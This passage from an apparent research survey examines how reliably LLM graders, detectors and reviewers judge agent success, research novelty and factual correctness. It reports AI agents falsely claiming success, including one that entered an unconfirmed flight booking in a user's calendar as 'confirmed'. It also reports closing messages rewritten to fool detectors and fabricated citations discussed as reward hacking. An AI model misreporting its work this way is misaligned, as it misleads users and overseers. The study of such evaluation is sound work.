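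If a team can review 10% of tau2-bench transcripts by hand, the detector finds 72% of the false successes, though half of its flags are false alarms, and the best grader finds 13%. The published precision figures imply that the two were tested on different mixtures of transcripts, with false successes making up about 7% of the detector's and about 45% of the grader's. At 45%, even a perfect grader that flagged 10% of transcripts could find only about 22% of the false successes. Applying the grader's hit and false-alarm rates to the 7% mixture raises its 13% to roughly 16%, so the detector keeps a large lead.

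The detectors don't check what happened either. Their strongest features include "has been", "successfully" and "refund of", which are also among the phrases that defined the labels. Hiding the 30 strongest features barely changed the result, and a detector that was not given the closing message did almost as well, so the detectors were not just recovering the labelling rule. But when Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Rewriting the closing messages fooled the detector in 20% of cases, about as often as it fooled the graders. The detector has an advantage because, unlike the graders, it was trained on examples with known outcomes and learned which surface features are associated with failure in one setting.

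### Graders of phone and computer agents

Phone and browser agents leave screenshots, which can show a grader what happened without relying on the agent's words. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had people label 931 phone-agent runs and tested six grading methods with five models each. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%.

They then examined the runs that at least four of five existing methods got wrong. There were 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini as the grader, mostly successes that it rejected, and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, including 71 failures that it passed. GPT-5-mini accepted a screen that only looked like the right one in 8 cases, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so in 17. GPT-5-mini also rejected 12 successes because it relied on the last screenshot when an earlier one showed the task done, and another seven because the change happened inside the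 phone and didn't appear in the screenshots. More careful reading could correct the 12, but correcting the seven would require access to the phone's state.

When Wang and colleagues gave graders the agent's reasoning along with three screenshots, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.9% and Qwen's stayed at 84.0%. This suggests that an agent's words can help a grader that also has other evidence, although the reasoning differs from a closing claim because it describes each step.

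*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied WebVoyager, an existing grader for browser agents that is given the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its actions. In one set of runs, the grader passed 45% of the failed runs with GPT-4o and 10% with GPT-5.2. But the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%, and its accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%, so in that set the newer model was mainly stricter.

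Rosset and colleagues' grader picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and lets them override the agent's claims. On 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, it passed 8% of failures, while WebVoyager's grader passed 28% using the same model, GPT-5.2. But it also rejected 31% of successes, compared with 18% for WebVoyager's. When the annotators saw its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. Similarly, in *iOSWorld* (2026), a phone-agent benchmark, a grader with the full record of actions wrongly passed 79 criteria, while one that judged step by step wrongly passed 188.

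Some graders make very few false passes. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), which covers 16 applications, people who could not see the grader's scores reviewed 480 runs that it had accepted. They judged 475 to be full successes and the other five to be partial successes. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its grader could generally detect from the tool calls when an agent had falsely claimed success, but it doesn't give a rate.

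The same study also describes an agent that falsely claimed to have booked two flights. No page it had captured confirmed the booking, but it entered both flights in the user's real calendar as "confirmed". A grader that checked the calendar instead of the booking would find supporting evidence that the agent itself had created.

### When a general norm replaces the rubric

Graders can also disregard a criterion when they have all the evidence needed to apply it. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 checks, each of a single rubric item against a research report or a coding agent's transcript. They removed items that depended on missing information, so nearly all the errors concern evidence that the grader had. Of 18 models, the best reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on reports (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and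 89.4% on coding transcripts (GPT-5.4), close to the human annotators' scores before they settled their disagreements.

In one coding case, the rubric required the agent to address the user in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a reply in English because it matched the language of the user's prompt, which is usually sensible but here contradicted the rubric. In another case, which Peng and colleagues condensed from a real one, the rubric required the assistant not to reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to disclose a password-like key but revealed the instruction while explaining why. The grader passed it because it had refused to reveal secrets. In both cases, the grader stated the norm it had applied, so a reader can catch the substitution by comparing the grader's explanation with the rubric. Peng and colleagues don't report how common such substitutions are.

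Their tests of grading procedure show that graders can easily miss evidence available to them. When one call asked for verdicts on four or five rubric items instead of one, every model tested became less accurate on coding transcripts, often by more than ten percentage points, although the transcript was the same. Repeating the call and taking a majority vote helped most models slightly. However, GPT-OSS-120B had about a fifth of the coding items that it usually got wrong, and a majority vote of nine calls was wrong on those items every time.

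## Do LLM reviewers judge whether research is new or whether it sounds new?

*PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) defines novelty as the degree to which a paper adds non-trivial findings to existing knowledge. A paper can't contain everything needed to judge whether its findings are new, because novelty also depends on earlier work. A manuscript can read the same whether or not another team published its result two years earlier. An agent's closing message can likewise read the same with or without a refund, but the transcript can contain the tool result that shows whether the agent issued one.

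An LLM reviewer may know earlier work from training, but not the most recent papers, which may be the most similar to the one under review. The manuscript also describes earlier work, but its authors chose which papers to cite and how to present them.

### What looks new on the page

The most obvious proxy for novelty is the authors' own claim to it, such as "we are the first to" or a list of contributions in the introduction. Other proxies are a stated gap, such as "no prior work has examined this problem in children", and an unusual combination of terms, such as a method from physics applied to poetry. These features probably correlate with novelty, since authors who did something first usually mention it, but authors who missed an earlier paper make the same claims just as confidently.

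Before LLM reviewers, researchers who automated novelty measurement also used proxies. Most relied on a paper's references or citations, according to *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025). One method adds each paper to a graph of authors, documents, keywords, topics and words, and scores it by how much the graph changes. This method at least compares the paper with a real collection of other papers. An LLM reviewer that has only the manuscript can judge an unusual pairing of terms only against what it learned in training.

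### Graders and experts choose different research questions

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested graders on research questions instead of whole papers. Research questions are easier to compare because they don't specify a method. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions that 746 recent computer science papers address. Six models read the earlier papers behind each question and proposed five questions of their own. Two graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the earlier work.

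For each measure, Sinhahajari and colleagues compared the reference question with the highest-scoring of a model's five questions. GPT-5.5 did best, and the table shows the share of cases in which both graders scored its best question above the reference.

| Measure | Each question scored alone | All six scored together |
|---|---|---|
| Non-obviousness | 27.2% | 49.1% |
| Originality | 38.4% | 46.0% |
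| Addressing a gap | 53.2% | 63.4% |

The graders gave fewer ties when they saw the questions together, and most of the former ties became wins for the generated questions. GPT-5.5's win rate on non-obviousness rose from 44.5% to 79.3% with Gemini as the grader, and from 43.3% to 53.3% with DeepSeek.

These rates overstate the graders' preference, because one reference question competes with the best of five generated ones. If all six questions were equally good and a grader never gave ties, a generated question would rank first five times in six, or 83% of the time. Gemini's 79.3% is therefore not evidence by itself that it preferred generated questions.

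The comparison with human experts is stronger evidence of a problem. Two experts used the graders' rubric for non-obviousness to judge 50 pairs of questions. Each pair contained a reference question and GPT-5.5's best question, and the experts didn't know which was which.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the reference | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
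| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Picking the best of five by the graders' scores still inflates the graders' figures here. But if those scores tracked what experts consider non-obvious, the selection should also have raised the experts' figures for GPT-5.5, yet both experts preferred the reference.

A serious limitation, though, is that models wrote the reference questions, not the papers' authors. Models identified each paper's most influential citations, its contributions and the gaps it addressed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then worded the question. People checked 50 of these questions and agreed that the source paper addressed each one, but that doesn't show that its authors started from that question. The experts were therefore comparing two questions written by models, one of which was based on a finished paper. Sinhahajari and colleagues had also chosen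 only published papers from the most cited tenth of their subfields, so the reference questions came from research that had already proved influential.

The benchmark also tests a narrower property than novelty. Its rubric scores originality only against the supplied background papers, so a question could earn full marks even if someone had answered it years earlier. Searching the wider literature would therefore not have settled the disagreement between graders and experts.

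### Narrow questions scored as novel

The experts said that many of the generated questions were worded like research gaps but were narrow, often just a small change to one background paper. Sinhahajari and colleagues suspect that the graders rewarded this wording, but they didn't reword the questions to test that.

They first tried to test narrowness by measuring how similar each question was to the background papers, but this failed because the reference questions were more similar. They then asked the graders to score how closely each question was tied to a single paper, dataset or metric, from 0 (broad) to 3 (tightly bound). The reference questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's averaged 1.17, even though the test used the broadest of the model's five questions. Of the 50 pairs the experts had judged, Gemini rated the reference question as less tied to its source in 41, and DeepSeek in 45.

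So the graders could recognise narrowness when asked about it, but they had not counted it against the same questions when they scored non-obviousness. Sinhahajari and colleagues also report that the graders' verdicts on narrowness matched the experts' verdicts on non-obviousness in up to 76% of pairs. Expert 1 matched the two graders in 72% and 76% of pairs, but Expert 1 and both graders nearly always chose the reference, so chance would produce matches in roughly 65% and 71%. Expert 2 matched them in 46% and 50%, slightly below chance. Narrowness may be part of what the experts disliked, but these figures don't establish it.

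Sinhahajari and colleagues got better evidence about the graders by removing some restrictive instructions from the prompt that generated the questions and running Gemini 3.1 Pro again. Its questions became as broad as the references, and their average score for being tied to a source fell from 1.00 to 0.47. But Gemini, acting as grader, gave them lower scores for originality (1.90, down from 2.39) and non-obviousness (1.46, down from 1.81). This suggests that the grader's novelty scores rose with narrowness or something that goes with it, perhaps because a narrow question contains more specific detail. The new prompt may also have changed other properties of the questions, so the test doesn't isolate the cause. The experts still preferred the reference to the broader questions in 62% and 56% of 50 new pairs.

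### Reviews that repeat the authors' claims

*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely a model's evaluation follows what authors say about their own work. It uses 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a language processing conference, along with the reviewers' comments on novelty. GPT-5 extracted the sentences in each introduction that describe what is new, about five per paper. Nineteen models received only those sentences and wrote positive, neutral and negative comments on each paper's novelty.

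For each of the authors' sentences, Wu and colleagues found the comment closest to it in content, scored the match from 1 to 5, and averaged the scores. GPT-4o scored 3.70 and the human reviewers 2.79. All eleven general-purpose models scored above the human reviewers. They call this measure "relevance" and treat a high score as a sign that the model understood the paper. They attribute the lower human score to reviewers drawing on their own knowledge instead of restating the introduction.

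The same measure also shows how much an evaluation repeats a paper's own claims, and a good novelty review must do more than that. In five papers that Wu and colleagues examined closely, GPT-4o and SEA-S, a model trained on peer reviews, based their positive comments almost entirely on the contributions the papers' authors had stated, and sometimes exaggerated them. Some of this was inevitable, because the models saw only the authors' claims while the human reviewers had the whole paper. The result shows how a model evaluates novelty when it has only those claims, but not how closely it would follow them if it had other evidence.

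Giving the models some earlier work changed little. When GPT-4o also received the titles and abstracts of five related papers, its match with the authors' sentences fell to 3.45, but it still covered only 22% of the points human reviewers made, compared with 23% before. The added papers came from three conferences between 2019 and 2022, so they would often not have included closely competing work.

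Wu and colleagues also deleted part of each paper's novelty description, mainly to check that the models weren't recalling reviews from training. The similarity between GPT-4o's mix of positive, neutral and negative comments and the reviewers' mix fell only slightly, from 0.680 to 0.637, where 1 means identical. A more direct test of substitution would be to add a false claim to be first to an otherwise unchanged paper and see whether the verdict improves.

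Earlier work found that LLM reviewers also tend to repeat the limitations that authors disclose. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) examined 500 papers with disclosed limitations and found that GPT-4o's reviews matched those limitations 4.5 times as closely as human reviews did. Repeating a disclosed limitation isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may be a real weakness, but this tendency gives authors a reason to disclose flaws they can easily fix.

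### Checking a review against earlier papers

*PRISM* tests whether the literature supports a review's claims about novelty. Loc and colleagues applied it to human reviews and reviews from five automated systems, covering 600 papers from three machine-learning conferences. A model extracts each novelty claim from a review. A program then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for related work published no later than the year of submission. A grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, compares the claim with each abstract and scores it from −2 (unsupported) to +2 (supported).

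Each claim's score is a weighted average over the three most relevant papers. If S̄ is the average over all the claims in a review, the review's novelty score is

NS = (S̄ + 2) / 4.

SEA-E, a model trained on peer reviews, scored highest at 0.854. Human reviews scored 0.802, and DeepReview scored lowest of the six at 0.769. On the original scale from −2 to +2, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is only about a third of a point.

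Of the five systems, only DeepReview searched the literature before writing its review. It was also the most cautious, calling the work novel in 41% of its novelty claims and leaving the matter unclear in 35%. SEA-E called the work novel in 83% of its claims, and human reviewers in 62% of theirs.

This ordering comes partly from the scoring. A claim that a paper is new gains support whenever the search finds no close match, but a claim that it isn't new gains support only if the search finds the particular earlier paper. A reviewer that praises everything therefore has an advantage, which grows as the search gets worse. The search was poor, recovering only 34% of the works that reviewers had cited, and researchers who audited it judged the evidence sufficient for only 17% of the claims. Loc and colleagues state that the score measures support within the retrieved papers and doesn't certify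 novelty, which makes it a declared proxy. But they recommend SEA for checking novelty claims because of its high score, which seems unwise when much of that score may come from failed searches.

*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for related work before judging novelty. It gathers the papers a submission cites and runs five searches for papers the submission doesn't cite. It keeps the 20 most relevant and extracts their methods, problems, results and novelty claims. GPT-4.1 then compares each contribution with the nearest earlier work. Its instructions require it to verify the relationship independently and to separate the differences that authors claim from those it can observe.

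On 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, the system matched a human reviewer's conclusion about novelty in 75.3% of cases, while two human reviewers of the same paper agreed in 62.8%. Its reasoning matched the human reasoning in 86.5% of cases, compared with 65.1% between humans. DeepReviewer, which also searched the literature, matched human conclusions in 51.5% of cases and human reasoning in 50.6%.

Most of the gain came from the instructions. The system agreed with reviewers' conclusions in 24.7% of cases with a simple prompt and 71.5% with the detailed one. Afzal and colleagues didn't test the detailed prompt without the retrieved papers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the search contributed. They had also written the prompt after studying reviews of the same 182 papers, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the assessments and judged how well they matched. These choices probably inflated the measured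 agreement. The results were respectable but less striking when three doctoral students compared the system's assessments with human ones. They preferred the system's in 36% of cases and called 41% ties.

The system also remained lenient. It was positive where the human reviewer was neutral or negative in 16.3% of cases, compared with 6.7% between human reviewers. Its evidence still depended heavily on the authors, because keyword searches alone recovered only 32% of the ten most relevant papers that the full system found. If authors leave out an important competing paper, the search may miss it too.

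### Disagreement without substitution

Reviewers can disagree about novelty even when they are all trying to judge it, so low agreement doesn't show that anyone has replaced the criterion. Afzal and colleagues found that some human reviewers disagreed because they judged the method while others judged the application, so both could be right about the same paper. Other disagreements arose because one reviewer knew more. Reviewers familiar with the history of protein design recognised earlier work behind one paper, while others called the same contributions new. The less informed reviewers didn't know about the earlier work, but may still have been trying to judge novelty.

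The lower scores for broader questions in RQ-Bench and the close match with authors' claims in *NovBench* are evidence of substitution because they link the evaluation to a visible feature. Neither proves it, since both set-ups allow other explanations. The split between graders and experts in RQ-Bench, however large, shows only that they disagree.

Raw agreement can mislead as well, because two reviewers who call nearly everything novel will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

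κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two experts in RQ-Bench agreed on 60% of pairs, but chance alone would give about 49%, so kappa is only about 0.21. Between an expert and a grader it is between 0.03 and 0.06. The experts therefore agreed with each other more than they did with the graders, but their verdicts on individual questions are a weak standard.

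Graders that search the literature don't always agree either. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), AI agents proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each searched arXiv and labelled every experiment as equivalent to existing work, a close variant or distinct. Claude labelled 387 as distinct and GPT-6.1 Sol labelled 298, and the kappa between the two graders' labels was 0.27.

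The totals imply that the graders agreed on about 77% of the experiments, compared with 69% expected by chance. They also imply that GPT-6.1 Sol found close prior work for about 25 of the 28 experiments that Claude had flagged, and for roughly 90 that Claude had not, so the disagreement was mostly one-sided. GPT-6.1 Sol may have searched better, or it may have counted looser matches as close variants. Kanke had no human labels to show which grader was right, and the result doesn't show that either grader relied on how new an experiment sounded.

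Kanke's instructions define "distinct" to mean that the grader found no work that answers the question. The label is therefore a declared proxy, since it records the result of a search rather than whether earlier work exists. The two graders could also answer "unknown" if they couldn't determine how new an experiment was, but neither did so for any of the 415 experiments.

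## What do graders score when asked about truth without a reference answer?

Judging novelty takes a search of earlier work, but a grader can sometimes check whether an answer is true by recalling or working out the right answer, as with the essay that named Sydney as Australia's capital. It can instead judge how plausible the answer looks. If a student writes that diplomats signed the Peace of Westphalia in 1658, a grader judging plausibility might mark the answer right because it gives an exact year and a confident account of the Thirty Years' War, although the year was 1648.

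Working out the answer is legitimate if the grader knows enough to do so reliably. Judging plausibility is proxy substitution if the grader then reports that the answer is correct. We can't tell from a single verdict which method the grader used, but the two should produce different patterns across many answers. A grader that works out the answers should be most accurate on questions it can solve, and more capable models should be more accurate overall. If the grader is judging plausibility, it should mistake well-written wrong answers for right ones.

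### Grading an exam without the answer key

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Jhen-Ke Lin tested how much of a grader's reliability comes from the official answer. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. When the graders had the full rubric, raising their reasoning effort changed the average mark by at most 0.006 of full marks, and six more expensive configurations gave almost the same marks.

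Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders. At an ICC of 1, all graders give an answer the same mark.

| What the graders had | ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and mark levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
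| None of these | 0.628 |

Without the official answer, graders' marks rose by an average of 0.074 of full marks, but the official answers, when submitted as student answers, dropped to 0.957. The effect depended on whether a model could solve the question on its own. The gap between strong and weak answers stayed as wide as before for a mathematics question and a civics question, but shrank to about a third for questions that a grader can check only against the official answer.

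Lin concludes that without the answer key, "grading turns back into answering". The grader has to solve the question before marking it, so its own ability matters again. GPT-5.6 Luna's marks differed from the full-rubric consensus by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. This gap of 0.029 between effort levels is about twice the gap when graders had the key.

The evidence is weak, because only five of the 12 questions separated the writers clearly enough for this comparison, and no person marked the answers. The experiment also doesn't show what the graders were judging when they couldn't solve a question. They may have rewarded plausible text, or they may have been unsure and given every answer a similar mark. On exam questions that came without a rubric, each grader's repeated marks varied least, apparently because nearly every answer received about the same mark, so consistent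 marks are weak evidence that a grader knows the answer.

### Wrong answers that graders accept

Without a reference answer, graders often give wrong answers too much credit. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in experiments covering three languages, reported in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgments on the sample where these were available. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 models rate single responses and found that the ratings bunched near the top of the scale, since most responses look good in isolation.

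Graders without a reference answer can underrate correct answers as well as overrate wrong ones. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small open models rate known-correct and known-wrong answers from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.91 without the reference and 4.90 with it, while wrong answers averaged 2.32 without it and 1.60 with it. The test with the reference was easy, however, because each correct answer was identical to the reference.

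The most detailed evidence on a current model comes from Han, Zhou and Yuan's *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026). They wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices was, and computed the answers from 45,441 experimental records. Six question-answering systems built on the open model Qwen3-14B produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Three models then graded every answer with the reference answer, with the material the system had retrieved, or with neither.

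| Grader | Evidence | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
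| Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Opus 5.5 graded almost perfectly with the reference answer and much worse without it. Retrieved passages hardly helped, because eight passages aren't enough to confirm a median that depends on hundreds of papers. Without the reference answer, Opus 5.5 rejected correct answers at a higher rate than it accepted wrong ones, so graders without a reference aren't always lenient.

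Opus 5.5 was lenient towards one system, which answered by querying the database of device records. Without the reference answer or the retrieved material, it accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for systems that searched text. It may have accepted exact figures from a database because they looked credible. But some errors were subtle, such as a mean reported as a median, so a grader that estimated the right answer from its own knowledge could have accepted them too. When Opus 5.5 also saw the queries and their results, it still accepted 26.0% of the system's wrong answers.

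The Qwen graders did worst on the system that answered from memory, without retrieval. It was right 4.2% of the time, yet both graders ranked it first of the six when they had no reference answer. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of the system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. This may reflect a preference for plausible text. Qwen3-14B also wrote the answers, though, so it may have worked out each one from the same faulty memory when it graded them. A grader can pass a wrong answer without proxy substitution if it makes the same mistake itself.

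An accurate average can hide all this. With the queries and results, Opus 5.5 put the database system's accuracy at 52.2%, almost exactly the true figure of 52.6%. But it had rejected 24.2% of the correct answers and accepted 26.0% of the wrong ones, and the two kinds of error cancelled out:

0.526 × 0.758 + 0.474 × 0.260 ≈ 0.522.

### Correct answers that the reference omits

A reference answer can also become a proxy for correctness. If a grader is reporting whether an answer is correct but checks only whether it matches the reference, it will mark down correct answers that the reference leaves out.

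In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested a program that accepted only exact matches to the reference on short factual questions. It rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. LLM graders can recognise a paraphrase, but other gaps in the reference still affect their scores. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues used 26 answers that were labelled wrong in EVOUNA, a public dataset, but that people judged factually correct. LLM graders that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.291 to 0.339 out of 1, while graders that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780.

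In a later sample from EVOUNA, about 30% of the answers labelled wrong were factually correct, whereas about 4% of those labelled correct were factually wrong. A match with the reference is therefore much stronger evidence of correctness than a mismatch is of error. Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, based on this difference. It accepts a match, and otherwise checks the answer against facts found by searching with only the question, so that the answer can't influence the search. FactForm gave correct answers an average score of 0.918, compared with 0.802 from a yes-or-no grader that saw only the references. But it also gave wrong answers more credit, 0.073 compared with 0.027.

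Whether a reference helps also depends on how many answers are acceptable. On questions with one correct answer, Kumar and colleagues found that their grader reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with the supporting text and 0.645 with neither. But on news summaries, showing the grader one human-written summary as well as the article lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%. Accurate summaries of the same article can include different facts. The grader seems to have relied on comparing sentences with the human-written summary, which was easier than checking them against the article, and treated whatever that summary left out as unsupported.

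An incomplete record can similarly mislead graders. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked graders to check whether answers cited internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced. Given the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When it was also given a record that wrongly listed the replaced standards as in force, it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9.

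Changing the record to the true statement "no replacement recorded" did not help. When warned that the record was incomplete, these three graders caught most of the replaced standards they had been missing, but they also went back to wrongly flagging standards that were still in force. Every standard that the graders wrongly flagged from the texts alone had a newer counterpart with a nearly identical title. The graders seem to have treated similar titles as a sign of replacement, so part of their success without the record may also have come from a proxy.

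### Citations as a sign of support

A citation doesn't show that its source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports from 14 models that search the web. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked, and the frontier models' links led to relevant pages more than 80% of the time. Yet only 24% to 77% of the cited claims passed a fact check, depending on the model. A grader that checks only whether links work and lead to relevant pages would miss many unsupported claims.

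*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models that chose between pairs of answers to scientific questions without access to the cited sources. After controlling for length and content, the study found that the models favoured answers that cited a wider mix of sources. When the mix was one standard deviation wider, an answer's chance of winning was 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points higher. Among human judges, who could open the sources, the difference was 1.8 points. Two of the models favoured answers with fewer citations, and the other two showed no clear preference about the number.

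These are correlations, but Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment that altered the reference lists of up to 169 answers but not the main text. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made the graders 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the web addresses so that titles pointed to the wrong pages had an effect of only 2 to 4 points, statistically significant for two of the four models. The graders, which couldn't open the pages, therefore reacted more to errors in the printed details than to mismatched addresses.

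A grader that did count citations would tend to reward invented ones. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained a preference model on surface features of citations alone, with no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the output of post-trained models 86% of the time, because they cited more. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. But the fabrication rate was also much higher after post-training, at 56.7% compared with 4.8% before. Naboulsi's preference model is not an LLM grader, and the study doesn't show that rewards for citations caused the fabrication.

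Citations can also make a model less willing to accept a claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested how seven models judged claims with and without citations. All seven rejected true claims more often when the claims had fabricated citations, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, citations reduced the errors of the Llama, Claude and GPT models but increased those of the Gemma models and Phi-4. The models may have rejected true claims because they noticed that the citations were fake. That would still be a substitution, because a fake citation doesn't make a claim false.

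A grader with a search tool may still fail to check a citation properly. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with online search enabled classified 100 references, half of them valid. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model scored 56% by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 88% of the valid ones.

### Which facts do stronger models still lack?

When Han and colleagues tested graders without reference answers, Opus 5.5 accepted far fewer wrong answers than the small Qwen models. But on questions that compared materials or asked about trends over time, where the answers depended on hundreds of papers, it agreed with the correct verdicts little or no more often than chance (kappa of at most 0.09). Giving it the reference answer raised kappa to at least 0.90.

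Without the reference, Opus 5.5 accepted 35.0% of wrong answers even on questions about a single paper. A paper may report results for many devices, so a number for the wrong device can look as plausible as the right one. Other questions depended on a convention, such as whether a record efficiency could come from a cell measured under indoor light. Extensive knowledge of solar cells may not be enough for a grader to identify which convention the question's author chose.

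More expensive models don't always check citations better. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models on 1,248 decisions about whether cited sources were relevant and supported the claims. On factual support, the differences between the models were too small to show that any was best.

Recent facts are also a problem for a grader that relies on memory. When the 13 models in *GhostCite* wrote references, the share that didn't exist rose with the publication year and reached 98.75% for 2025. *GhostCite* tested writing rather than grading, but a grader working from memory would lack the same papers. A newer model's training data will include those papers but not any published after it was trained.

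A search can supply recent facts if they are public. Local facts are harder to find. FactForm searches Wikipedia, which covers some regions and languages thinly. In those areas, it more often fails to find support for a correct answer that the reference omits. Neither training nor a public search supplies private facts such as a shop's billing records.

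## Why do graders give a verdict instead of saying they cannot tell?

A grader that has no access to the billing record could return "cannot assess", but graders rarely do. The prompt may not offer that option, or may discourage it. Training may have taught the model to give a verdict anyway. The grader may also fail to detect that information is missing. These causes can act together, and experiments have only partly separated them.

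### Prompts without the right option

A prompt that accepts only TRUE or FALSE, like the one in *AJ-Bench*, rules out abstention. Fact-checking prompts usually offer "not enough information", but they may lack an option for conflicting evidence. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave graders 150 claims for which a dataset's annotators had found evidence on both sides. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen). The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods.

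Three older models graded each claim, and the majority answer became the verdict. When the models could answer only "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information", the verdict was "supports" or "refutes" on 88.7% of the claims. With "conflicting" as a fourth option, this fell to 18.7% of the claims. The mask claim was one of these, and the graders called it refuted with an average confidence of 0.96.

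The extra option explains only part of the drop, because the prompt that offered it also pushed graders to use it, with four conditions and three worked examples. Four newer models picked a side on 21% to 48% of the claims with this prompt, and on 59% to 64% with a prompt that only named the four options. So graders need the option, but they may not use it unless the instructions push them to. The exact rates are uncertain, because Xu started an independent check of the dataset's labels but didn't finish it.

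Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found an even larger effect of wording, though in small open models answering factual questions rather than grading. The prompt told the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, and on average they abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%.

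The added line didn't make the models follow the threshold, since raising it from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. When the prompt forbade abstention, the models got 35% to 61% of the questions right, so by abstaining on 91% they were also declining many that they could have answered. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model can identify the questions it should decline.

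### Instructions to abstain rarely

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that grades each rubric criterion in a separate model call. On a yes-or-no criterion, the grader answers MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS and gives a short reason. The default prompt, quoted in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), defines CANNOT_ASSESS as "Insufficient evidence to determine either way (use rarely)".

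The definition of MET may encourage substitution more directly. A criterion counts as MET if "the thing described in the criterion IS present in the submission". That works for a criterion about the text itself, such as whether an essay names a cause of a war. But if the criterion is "the refund was issued", the grader has to look for a refund in the agent's message, which can contain only a claim that one was issued.

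On criteria with several levels, the option reads "Cannot assess / not applicable". The prompt reserves it for submissions that are too garbled to evaluate, point to inaccessible content or give no basis for judging the question. It also warns against using the option when the grader is uncertain but has some evidence. A confident closing message is some evidence, so a grader that followed this instruction would give a verdict on the refund.

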